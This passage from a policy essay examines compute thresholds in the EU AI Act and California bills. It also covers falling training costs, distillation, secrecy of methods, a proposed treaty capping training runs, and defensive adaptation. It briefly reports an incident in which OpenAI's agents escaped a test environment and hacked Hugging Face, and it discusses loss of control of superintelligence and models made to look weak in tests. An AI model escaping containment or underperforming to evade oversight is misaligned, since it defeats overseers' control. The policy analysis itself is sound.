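If the first model took ten times as much compute, 10²⁸ FLOP, every figure in the 3× row would rise by only 2.1 years. All these times are probably too long for developers who can learn from a stronger model. At Scher's catch-up rate of 20× a year, a capability that first took 10²⁷ FLOP would drop below 10²⁶ FLOP in about nine months and below 10²⁵ in a year and a half. A treaty that banned training above a fixed limit would go out of date in the same way.

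Some models with strong general abilities already fall below the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took only around half that much compute, but it matched Grok 4, which took far more, on Epoch AI's capability index. In biology, even a threshold set specifically for the field may be too high. RoseTTAFold took roughly 70 times less compute than the 10²³ FLOP threshold in Biden's executive order, and a harmful model trained with the same amount of compute would also have fallen below it.

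In SB 53's findings, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, California's legislators acknowledge that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that the state may then need more legislation.

Lawmakers could lower the threshold as requirements fall, dividing it by r every year to keep covering the same capability. If r is 3, a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would fall to 1.1 × 10²⁴ in just over four years. Ai2 used that much compute to train the larger Olmo 3 model, so the law would then cover groups like Ai2 whether or not their models could do any harm. Officials would also have to keep track of many more developers, because a run of that size costs between $1 million and $2 million at recent rental prices for compute.

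### Ordinary models above the threshold

Growing budgets cause the opposite failure, in which a fixed threshold covers too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will have been trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028 (90% interval), with a median of 165. For 10²⁶ FLOP, the interval is 45 to 148 and the median is 81.

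They began with the world's total AI compute, which they expect to grow about 4.1× a year. They assigned 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They then divided this training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern from 2017 to 2023. In that period, each tenfold range of model size received roughly ten times as much total compute as the range below it, so each range contained about the same number of models. As the largest training run grows, more of these ranges lie above a fixed threshold, and more models are added above it each year than the year before.

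The forecast could be too low or too high. It uses a database of notable models, so it misses many lesser-known ones. But it also includes models that developers may never offer in Europe, and image and video models that may not count as general-purpose under the AI Act. The result is also sensitive to the share of the world's training compute that goes into the largest run, a share that has varied widely in the past.

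Kumar and Manning started from about 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and two above 10²⁶ in April 2025. Epoch AI found 33 above 10²⁵ in mid-2025, which still seems to be the latest careful count. To reach the median forecast from there, the number would have to grow about 1.6-fold a year, to around 65 by the end of 2026. The estimate of 65 is an interpolation, but growth has probably not been much slower. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the European threshold within months.

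Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) similarly projects that about 30 notable models will exceed the American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 (10 in its low scenario, 80 in its high one) and more than 200 by the start of 2030 (61 and 528). These totals count each new training run once, so DeepSeek-V3 and R1, which DeepSeek built from V3, count as one model. A law that counted every variant separately would cover more models.

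The burden of regulation depends more on the number of developers than on the number of models, since a company can reuse much of its safety work from one model to the next. The 33 models in Epoch AI's count came from 12 developers. At the same ratio, 165 models would mean about 60 developers, many of them far from the frontier. If chip rental prices fall in line with improvements in chips, the price of a 10²⁵ FLOP run will fall from about $12–16 million to $5–7 million by the end of 2028, which many startups could afford. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that too broad a definition puts unnecessary rules on fairly harmless models.

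That is a good argument for raising the threshold if its purpose is to identify the leading models, but a threshold meant to catch dangerous capabilities now needs a very different number. Suppose that in December 2023, 10²⁵ FLOP correctly marked both the frontier and some dangerous capability. If frontier compute grew 5× a year and the compute needed for that capability fell 3× a year, then three years later the frontier would be at about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP and the capability at 3.7 × 10²³. The second number is about 3,400 times smaller, so no single threshold could mark both.

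### What a training total leaves out

When legislators drafted the AI Act, pre-training made up 90–99% of training compute, according to a 2025 article by Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind. Adding up all the training operations worked reasonably well then, because nearly all of them served the same purpose. It works less well now that some operations improve a model far more than others.

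The article's main example is OpenAI's o1, which the company probably built from GPT-4o. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond and 50% on the hardest problems in MATH, while o1 scored 77% and 95% at its highest setting. The extra training probably took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, so it would barely have changed where the model stood relative to a legal compute threshold. OpenAI hasn't confirmed these details, and some of the gain came from letting o1 reason for longer on each question.

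The compute used for reasoning training was also growing about tenfold every three to five months, much faster than for pre-training. If reasoning training comes to make up most of the total compute, the count will at least reflect that growth. But a law would still give every operation the same weight, and nobody yet knows what the right weights would be.

Distillation is harder to deal with because most of the relevant compute was used to train another model, the teacher. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the teacher's training compute. According to the article, regulators usually count only the student's training, not the much larger run that trained the teacher.

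Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. For the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek used as a student, that threshold is about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek's distillation run used about 1,500 times less compute. The version of the RAISE Act that New York legislators passed in 2025 had a special rule for models distilled from frontier models, but it applied only if the distillation compute cost more than $5 million. DeepSeek's run would have cost less than $1,000.

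The rules also differ on synthetic data. The AI Act counts the compute used to generate it, but Biden's order did not. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating this data took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training, an unusually high share. Neither rule handles newer methods well, such as using models to build whole practice environments or training a separate model to grade answers during reinforcement learning.

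Finally, a model can become more capable after training ends, when someone gives it tools or lets it work for longer. A threshold based on training compute doesn't account for this. Counting the compute used to run the model would hardly help, because an attacker can gain a lot of ability from an amount too small for any threshold to usefully capture. AISI's simulated cyberattacks ran for 100 million tokens. A model with 37 billion active parameters, like DeepSeek's, needs about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to process that many tokens, which is less than a millionth of 10²⁵ FLOP.

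### The dispute over using compute as a filter

In the standard defence of thresholds, published in 2024, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue that regulators should use training compute only as a first filter to find models that deserve a closer look, and should base any requirements to reduce risk on other evidence. Compute suits this role because a developer can estimate it before training starts and outsiders can check it afterwards. Compute also tracks cost, so the rules mostly fall on companies that can afford to comply.

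Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* applies the same argument to dangers that don't exist yet. If a capability such as help with biological weapons will appear first in the models that use the most compute, regulators should test every model above a threshold and restrict only those that turn out to be dangerous. If a generation of models passes, regulators can raise the threshold for the next. Other filters, such as the number of users, often can't be measured until after release. Without any filter, every startup would have to pay for expensive tests of models that are very unlikely to be dangerous.

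Sara Hooker, who then led Cohere's non-profit research lab, made the best-known case against thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker argues that the relationship between compute and risk is very uncertain and keeps changing, so a fixed threshold will probably miss the risks it is meant to catch. One piece of evidence is that small models often outperform much larger ones. For example, Meta's Llama 3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, an older model with 22 times as many parameters.

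The example is less striking when measured in compute, because Llama 3 trained on far more text than Falcon. By the rule from the first section, Llama 3 took about 7 × 10²³ FLOP and Falcon took about 3.8 × 10²⁴, roughly five times as much. Both are also well below 10²⁵ FLOP, so comparing them can't show whether the most dangerous models appear above that level. Hooker's broader point has held up better, since Kimi K2.5 and Grok 4 differ far more in compute and fall on opposite sides of both thresholds.

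Neither side thinks compute measures danger precisely. Hooker recommends thresholds that change over time, combined with other measures of risk. The more important disagreement is whether regulators mainly need to catch a dangerous capability when it first appears or also when it spreads.

The filter argument works well for the first appearance of a capability. Claude Mythos Preview came from Anthropic, one of the biggest spenders on compute. But within months, Z.AI used much less compute to train a model that came close to matching it at building exploits, and published the weights. A filter for the largest runs gives regulators some warning of what smaller developers will soon be able to do, but it places no obligations on those developers. Transformer's article deliberately doesn't address how capabilities spread later.

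The warning about costs for startups also seems too strong now. Extended testing by biology or security experts is expensive, but an automated test of hacking ability can cost under $100 per attempt. A company that has just spent $10 million on training could afford to run a few automated tests first and pay for expert testing only if the results were worrying.

### Comparing the repairs

Suppose a firm with 60 employees and $20 million in revenue trains a model using 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the model can build working exploits for widely used software. The firm would be below every general threshold described above.

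| Repair | Would it cover this firm? |
|---|---|
| Regular revision of a fixed threshold | Only if regulators lower it below 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Threshold relative to the largest run | No, and the threshold keeps moving further away |
| Capability tests | Yes, if someone tests the model before release |
| Rules based on revenue, staff or spending | No |

#### Regular revision

California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required the state's Government Operations Agency to update the definition of a covered model by January 2027 and every year after that. SB 53 is weaker. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, legislators removed the Attorney General's power to adjust one of the bill's definitions by regulation. The state's Department of Technology must instead recommend changes every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but legislators would have to pass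 a new law to adopt them.

An annual review would be frequent enough if requirements fell 2× or 3× a year. At 10× a year, the threshold could be ten times too high just before each review. A timetable also doesn't determine whether regulators should raise or lower the threshold. Most of the political pressure is to raise it, but if 10²⁶ FLOP were the right level for the exploit-building capability today and requirements fell 3× a year, regulators would have to keep lowering it for more than three years before it covered the hypothetical firm.

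SB 1047 also had a dollar threshold. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* shows that the bill would have covered some fine-tuned models if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, adjusted for inflation. A dollar threshold spares companies with small budgets, but it doesn't account for capabilities getting cheaper. If each year chips give 49% more computation per dollar and efficiency triples, after three years $10 million will buy what about $890 million buys today. A small firm could eventually afford a dangerous model without spending enough to trigger the rule.

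#### Thresholds relative to the largest run

A relative threshold might cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning estimate that about 14 to 16 new models a year would qualify from 2025 to 2028, with a 90% interval of 6 to 35. Regulators could plan for such a stable number, and they wouldn't have to argue about when to raise the threshold.

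A threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run works well for a rule aimed only at the leading developers. With Grok 4's estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP as the largest run, the threshold would be 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than twice the generous estimate for GLM-5.3. As the largest run grows, the threshold rises and excludes increasingly capable models. Companies also rarely disclose their compute, so a developer might not know whether the rule covered it unless a regulator announced a figure in advance.

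#### Capability tests

Testing is the only one of these fixes that directly measures what a model can do. Article 51 of the AI Act already lets the Commission classify a model on the basis of benchmarks and other tools, whatever its training compute. That could cover the hypothetical firm even though a compute filter would miss it.

However, someone has to know that the model needs testing. Once a developer has published the weights, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3, a worrying test result comes too late to keep them from attackers, so small developers would need a legal duty to test before release. A compute threshold also lets a developer work out before training whether the rules will apply, which a test can't do. And a developer that wants to avoid regulation has a reason to make its model look weak in tests.

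I think the most promising approach combines a low compute threshold with cheap automated tests. Developers above, say, 10²⁴ FLOP would test their models for a few specific dangers before release, and only those with worrying results would face full evaluations and further duties. This would cover the hypothetical firm without regulating it as heavily as OpenAI, but it would add some cost for developers of harmless models and still miss small, specialised biology models.

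#### Size and spending

Rules could also apply to companies instead of individual models. This avoids many of the counting problems, since a company's total spending includes its experiments, teacher models and synthetic data. Epoch AI and its co-writers suggest organisation-level regulation partly for this reason.

A proposed California ballot initiative went furthest in adding measures of company size to a compute threshold. The initiative, the California Attorney General's *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, lists training compute above 10²⁶ FLOP alongside a market value above $10 billion, more than $1 billion raised for AI, more than $500 million in yearly AI research spending or AI revenue, and more than 500 AI employees. It also requires the company to have frontier capabilities.

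Whether a developer is covered can depend on the measure used. Z.AI's revenue in 2025 was far below SB 53's $500 million threshold, but its market value in 2026 was far above the initiative's $10 billion threshold. The hypothetical firm would be below all of the initiative's limits. Under SB 53, the heaviest duties apply only to developers that exceed both the compute and the revenue thresholds. Adding the revenue condition can spare startups, but it cannot bring in a small developer that falls below the compute threshold.

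### The European review and American proposals

Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the threshold, and to add benchmarks and indicators, when this is necessary to reflect the state of the art. It gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons. The Commission can do this without a new law, through a delegated act that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object. The wording doesn't specify whether the threshold should go up or down. Better algorithms are a reason to lower a threshold that tracks a fixed level of danger, but "state of the art" could easily mean the leading models, which would justify raising it.

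Most of the known pressure is for a higher threshold. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted to raise it to reduce the burden on local companies. France's Mistral was the only European developer in Epoch AI's mid-2025 count. Experts including Yoshua Bengio supported revising the threshold and adding a way for developers to rebut the presumption. The Act already has a narrow rebuttal mechanism, so they presumably wanted a broader or easier one.

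The Commission has moved slowly. It planned to brief member states on the subject in September 2025. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) described an internal note that listed the review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities. Two months later, the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, according to Bertuzzi. A package of amendments to the Act took effect on 27 July (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), but the AI Act Service Desk's consolidated text of that date still sets the threshold at 10²⁵ and marks no change to Article 51. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have amended the threshold.

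Raising the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP would roughly halve the number of models above it at the end of 2028, from 165 to 81 by Kumar and Manning's median estimates. But if the compute needed for a dangerous capability falls 3× a year, it would also drop below the higher threshold 2.1 years sooner. The Commission could offset this by individually designating dangerous models below the new threshold. However, the internal note gave low priority to further work on the criteria for systemic risk, which the Commission would need for these decisions.

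In the United States, the argument has mostly been about how many startups a threshold would affect. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says that American bills often set a high threshold. Anthropic's draft federal bill uses 10²⁵ FLOP instead, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). The technology investor David Sacks objected in October 2026 that this threshold would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. Judging by the forecasts above, "most" is an exaggeration, but Sacks is right that a fixed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would come to include many companies that no one now considers frontier developers.

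Exceeding the compute threshold doesn't guarantee much oversight either. When OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, California officials said the incident didn't meet SB 53's separate reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, November 2026) recommends further-reaching rules: baseline standards for all AI companies, independent testing during training, development and deployment, and a power to order emergency shutdowns. If legislators apply the standards to all AI companies, small developers will have duties however little compute they use, and the state will have to decide how much testing to require of a firm whose training run cost $1 million.

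## Withholding methods, restricting research or preparing defences

Legal thresholds and tests do little about methods and weights that are already public. Developers could act earlier by not publishing their methods. Governments could agree to ban large training runs everywhere, along with the research that makes small runs more powerful. Or societies could accept that dangerous capabilities will spread and prepare defences before they do.

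### Keeping methods secret

Once a method is published, nobody can take it back, and more people can use it as compute gets cheaper. That is a good reason for caution when no one yet knows what the method will make possible, since a developer that withholds it can still publish it later.

Methods that save compute need particular care because they can reduce the compute needed for many other capabilities. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, compares the theft of methods with the theft of weights. Stolen weights give the thief one model that works immediately. A stolen training method requires chips, data and engineers, but a group that has them can use it to improve every model it trains afterwards.

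Suppose a developer withholds a method that halves the compute needed for training, and nobody else discovers it. If other improvements cut requirements 3× a year, outsiders will make up for the missing method in under eight months, or in under four months if the rate is 10× a year.

Others often do discover a withheld method. The evidence on how long that takes comes mostly from a few cases. David Baker's group took seven months to get fairly close to AlphaFold 2 from an outline, and several companies built reasoning models within months of o1. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, because once one laboratory shows that something is possible, others put serious effort into doing it too. A training trick that leaves no visible trace in the finished model could stay secret for longer. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest that an innovation can give its owner an advantage for anything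 from weeks to years, but they did not measure this. The known cases are also a biased sample, since outsiders can't count the secrets that companies have kept.

The statistical evidence on the value of private methods is mixed. Mertens and colleagues found that Microsoft had a 60-fold advantage over small developers, which suggests that such methods are valuable, but DeepSeek's advantage was only 2.3-fold. Efficiency also varied about 41-fold among models from the same developer, even after allowing for release dates, so having good private methods doesn't guarantee an efficient model. The least compute needed for a modest score fell nearly 8,000-fold across all developers, small ones included, but only 50-fold among major developers. Some small developers had evidently found ways to reach that score with very little compute, perhaps by distilling stronger models or training for the test.

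Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get* argues that AI companies don't have much "secret sauce", because open-weight models are not far behind closed ones despite having less compute and worse data. The small gap is weaker evidence than it seems, because distillation can pass on the results of a secret method without revealing the method. Open models could therefore stay close even if the leading companies had many secrets.

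Methods also leak through the people who know them. The 20 experts consulted for the RAND study considered this route highly feasible even for the least capable adversaries. Some of the most valuable ideas, including the central mechanism of the Transformer, are simple enough to leak through an overheard phone call. Companies can sue, though a court can't erase what an engineer already knows. Bloomberg Government's *AI Will Force Trade Secret Calculus Shift, Escalate Tactics* mentions a lawsuit in which xAI accuses OpenAI of poaching its staff.

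Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe five levels of protection. The first two are mostly ordinary good practice. The top two would require isolated facilities, government-style vetting, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. These measures would probably slow a company's own research, and some might be impossible without government help.

Secrecy has drawbacks for everyone else too. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* points out that leading models are kept inside companies for months before release, while the public, policymakers and outside auditors can't see the dangers they may pose. If the methods are secret as well, outsiders will find it harder to predict what the next model will do. Developers could reduce this problem by showing their methods to independent evaluators in confidence.

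That would not replace the progress that developers share. Mertens and colleagues estimate that shared improvements made compute go 7.5 times as far in late 2024 as in early 2023. If everyone stopped publishing, universities and small companies would probably lose the most, because they can't afford to repeat the leaders' experiments.

Secrecy is easier to justify for some methods than for others. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues single out techniques that are applied after pre-training and need little compute, which could let a small team make a freely available model much more capable. If such a technique mainly improves a dangerous skill, withholding it for even a few months may be worthwhile, and doing so does little harm to other research.

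### A treaty to cap training

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI proposed a much more drastic response in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Their draft treaty would stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until it can be done safely. They mainly fear that such a system would escape human control and cause human extinction, and they consider reduced misuse by criminals or terrorists a further benefit of the treaty.

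| Activity | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with advance approval and monitoring |
| Training below 10²² FLOP | Allowed without approval |
| Further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Groups of chips more powerful than 16 H100s | Allowed only in declared, monitored facilities |

These limits are low by current standards. Ai2's larger Olmo 3 model, which took about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, would slightly exceed the cap. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so the rule on chips would affect many companies and universities but very few individuals. People could keep using existing models, and the treaty allows exceptions to the training limits for areas such as medicine and self-driving cars.

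The United States and China would lead the coalition, and each could veto decisions. Countries would have 120 days to move their larger groups of chips into declared facilities. Before any training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, American and Chinese inspectors would both have to give written approval, and the developer could use only methods on an approved list. A technical body could change the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the two governments agreed to keep it.

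The treaty also restricts research, because better methods would otherwise undermine the cap. If a capability needs 10²⁴ FLOP today and requirements fall 3× a year, then after 4.2 years a developer could reach it with 10²² FLOP and would no longer need approval. Sixteen H100s running at half their rated speed could do that much computation in about two weeks.

Governments could respond by lowering the limits. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), by Anthony Aguirre, proposes an international agency with the power to do this. But each reduction would bring smaller computers under supervision. Scher and colleagues expect that, if progress continued, ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous, and they think monitoring those would be wrong even if it were possible. They also worry about sudden jumps in efficiency. By one estimate, the Transformer alone reduced compute needs 7.2-fold,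 equal to almost two years' progress at 3× a year, and another such jump might come with little warning.

They would therefore restrict research that makes general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, work on better AI chips, and anything that makes the treaty harder to verify. Countries could not fund, teach or publish research that the treaty prohibits outright. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue.

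### Why the starting date matters

In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett of MIRI lists 15 developments that could prevent governments from restraining AI later, and rates how hard each would be to reverse. He judges that governments could still correct a lack of enforcement and could recover untracked chips with difficulty, but that continued algorithmic progress would be almost impossible to reverse.

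The rating makes sense because a useful method soon exists in many papers, programs and people's memories. A treaty might slow the discovery of new methods, but those already known would remain available. If compute requirements fall 3× a year, a compute cap agreed three years from now would have to be 27 times lower than one agreed today to prevent the same capability. At 10× a year, it would have to be 1,000 times lower.

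Waiting also gives someone time to train a catastrophically dangerous model. Training one might take 10,000 chips or more, but a few would be enough to run it, so governments would have to watch far more computers once it existed. Nobody also has a reliable way to prove to a rival state that every copy of a model has been deleted.

Barnett expects no clear warning before it is too late and recommends preparing early. Governments could track chips, keep chip production concentrated in a few places, and develop ways to monitor how chips are used, without halting AI development. These measures would cost much less than the full treaty and would also be useful for milder rules. Barnett's ratings are judgements, though, and it may still be possible to slow progress that is almost impossible to reverse.

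### Could anyone enforce limits on research?

Much AI research takes little compute. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that around half the innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 came from work using less computing capacity than eight H100 chips. Scher knows of no way to reliably find every group of chips that small.

Larger experiments are easier to notice. Researchers need them because many ideas that work in small models fail in big ones, and to find improvements that depend on scale, such as the Transformer. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* puts the Transformer's benefit at 10–50× at large scale. A cap on training would make such methods harder to discover as well as to use.

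Scher also estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can push the frontier forward, and that most would obey a ban. Scher informally guesses that a ban would cut research effort to 1–10% of its previous level. If progress slowed in proportion, 10% of the effort would raise efficiency by about 12% a year instead of tripling it. The hundredfold fall in required compute, from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP, would take 42 years instead of 4.2.

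That is probably too hopeful. The first researchers to stop might not be the most productive ones, and cutting effort by 90% may not cut progress by 90%. AI agents can also do some of the work, as Prime Intellect's 10,000 speedrun experiments showed. If they come to do most of it, interviewing human researchers will reveal much less about the research being done.

Scher lists 28 measures that could help governments check compliance or prevent violations. They include rewards for whistleblowers, auditors who work inside AI companies, and AI systems that review code and report only suspected violations. Some have precedents. The American nuclear regulator, for example, has stationed inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978. But Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, concluded that the vast majority of the approaches to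 checking AI treaties that they studied needed years of development. Physical inspections could often replace missing technology if countries let foreign inspectors into their data centres. Some governments and companies would probably still try to evade monitoring.

Enforcing the rules could also be dangerous. Scher and colleagues would start with diplomacy and sanctions, but they would let countries take stronger action to disrupt a project that refuses to stop. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* notes that nuclear non-proliferation has required decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Controls on nuclear weapons were at least somewhat enforceable because the weapons depend on enriched uranium. Large training runs similarly depend on advanced chips, but controlling chips becomes less effective as fewer are needed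 to reach a given capability.

### What the treaty would cost

A halt lasting decades would delay useful general-purpose AI along with dangerous AI. The exceptions for specialised systems would preserve some benefits, but not those that depend on better general models. The United States would also give up its technological lead, and AI companies and their investors could lose a lot of money.

Many people would object more to the power that the treaty gives governments. American and Chinese officials would control the limits, and national authorities would track researchers. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse these powers, but think the current path is more dangerous, because as few as one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. They suggest narrow legal authority and transparency as safeguards.

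The argument for the treaty is much stronger for someone who expects superintelligence soon than for someone mainly worried about hacking or biological weapons, who would have to accept the same powers for a smaller benefit. The treaty also can't recall open-weight models, including any that already help attackers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments aren't ready to sign it, and suggest starting with measures that build trust and transparency.

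### Using the delay to prepare

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) against trying to indefinitely prevent misusable AI from spreading. She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a small nuclear weapon kept shrinking. Inspectors could start by watching enrichment plants, but would eventually have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. Controls on AI would likewise become more intrusive and less effective.

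Toner suggests using the "adaptation buffer", the time between when people can clearly foresee a dangerous capability and when it becomes widely available. This approach includes some secrecy, because developers can lengthen the buffer by keeping new models private for a while. Better tests and forecasts can also lengthen it by giving defenders an earlier start.

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) define adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a given capability at a given level of spread. Suppose twice as many groups gain the ability to break into computers with a known flaw, but owners fix the flaw on three-quarters of those computers. All else being equal, the expected number of break-ins would halve. Bernardi and colleagues argue that controlling development and access gets harder as the number of developers grows, and that it blocks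 good uses along with bad ones.

For cybersecurity, Toner suggests training the operators of critical infrastructure, building the best models' abilities into widely used defensive software, and planning how to recover from major attacks. Pilz and colleagues write that leading developers could use their models to find software flaws before attackers using weaker models can exploit them. Because these developers have more chips, they could also run more copies of their models than an attacker could, and this advantage might remain even after the models stopped improving.

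Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, was an early test of this idea. The organisations had about four months before Z.AI's GLM-5.3 came close to matching Mythos Preview at building exploits. The delay was useful, but finding a flaw doesn't protect users until they install the fix, as the Firefox exploits built with GLM-5.3 showed. Faster updates may therefore matter as much as a better model for finding flaws.

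### When attack is easier than defence

A lead in AI may help much less against biological threats. Pilz and colleagues point out that even with a very good protein model, defenders might not find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker model. A cure would also need testing and manufacturing, which can take far longer than running a model.

Some defences don't depend on having the better model. Companies that make DNA to order can screen requests for dangerous sequences, and governments can control laboratory equipment and stockpile masks. Toner also suggests better disease monitoring, broad-spectrum antiviral drugs, and factories that can quickly increase vaccine production.

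Scher and colleagues doubt that defensive measures are enough. They expect at least one new technology to be both catastrophic and too hard to defend against. Even where defences eventually succeed, attackers may have the advantage for long enough to do great damage. Pilz and colleagues generally support preparing defences, but also want governments to be ready to restrict capabilities that give attackers a strong advantage.

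The four-month average lag that Epoch AI found for open-weight models in early 2026 may be long enough to fix a list of software flaws, but not to develop a new vaccine or replace a power grid's control systems. Defenders would have to start that slower work before any model had the dangerous capability. Toner judged in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, partly because OpenAI's own tests suggested that its models were close to giving meaningful help.

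Toner admits that adaptation could fail if several threats arrived within a few years, and does not offer it as an answer to AI systems escaping human control. People have long experience of dangerous tools in the wrong hands, but none of machines more capable than themselves. Much of the disagreement between Toner and the MIRI researchers arises because Toner is addressing misuse, while they want to prevent loss of control. A society might recover from a serious cyberattack and strengthen its defences, but it might never recover from losing control of a superintelligence.

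### How the speed of the fall affects each response

The table shows how long each response could remain effective at different rates. The second column assumes that nobody discovers the withheld method, and the third assumes that the treaty leaves research unrestricted. The last column assumes that a follower's compute stays constant and that nobody publishes the leader's weights.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Delay from withholding a method that halves compute | Time for a capability to fall from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP | Time for a follower to match a model trained with ten times its compute |
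|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 12 months | 6.6 years | 3.3 years |
| 3× | 8 months | 4.2 years | 2.1 years |
| 10× | 4 months | 2.0 years | 12 months |
| 20× | 3 months | 1.5 years | 9 months |

If compute requirements fall 2× a year, keeping one important method secret could give defenders a useful amount of time, and a treaty could work for several years with few limits on research. If they fall 10× or 20× a year, keeping one method secret would help little, and a compute cap without limits on research would soon need lowering. A treaty therefore depends most on controlling research when research is moving fastest.

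How well each policy works also depends on why compute requirements are falling. The highest estimates of the fall include savings from training on stronger models' outputs. Withholding papers would do little to prevent those savings, but limiting access to the strongest models could do more. If most of the fall instead comes from a few methods that work best at large scale, secrecy and a training cap would both be more effective.

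Adaptation depends less on training costs than the last column suggests, because one developer can end the delay for everyone by publishing a model's weights. The rate still affects how soon a developer can do that. Since nobody knows the rate well, governments have good reason to start with the slowest defences, such as vaccine production and disease monitoring, which take years to build however fast AI improves and also protect against natural epidemics.
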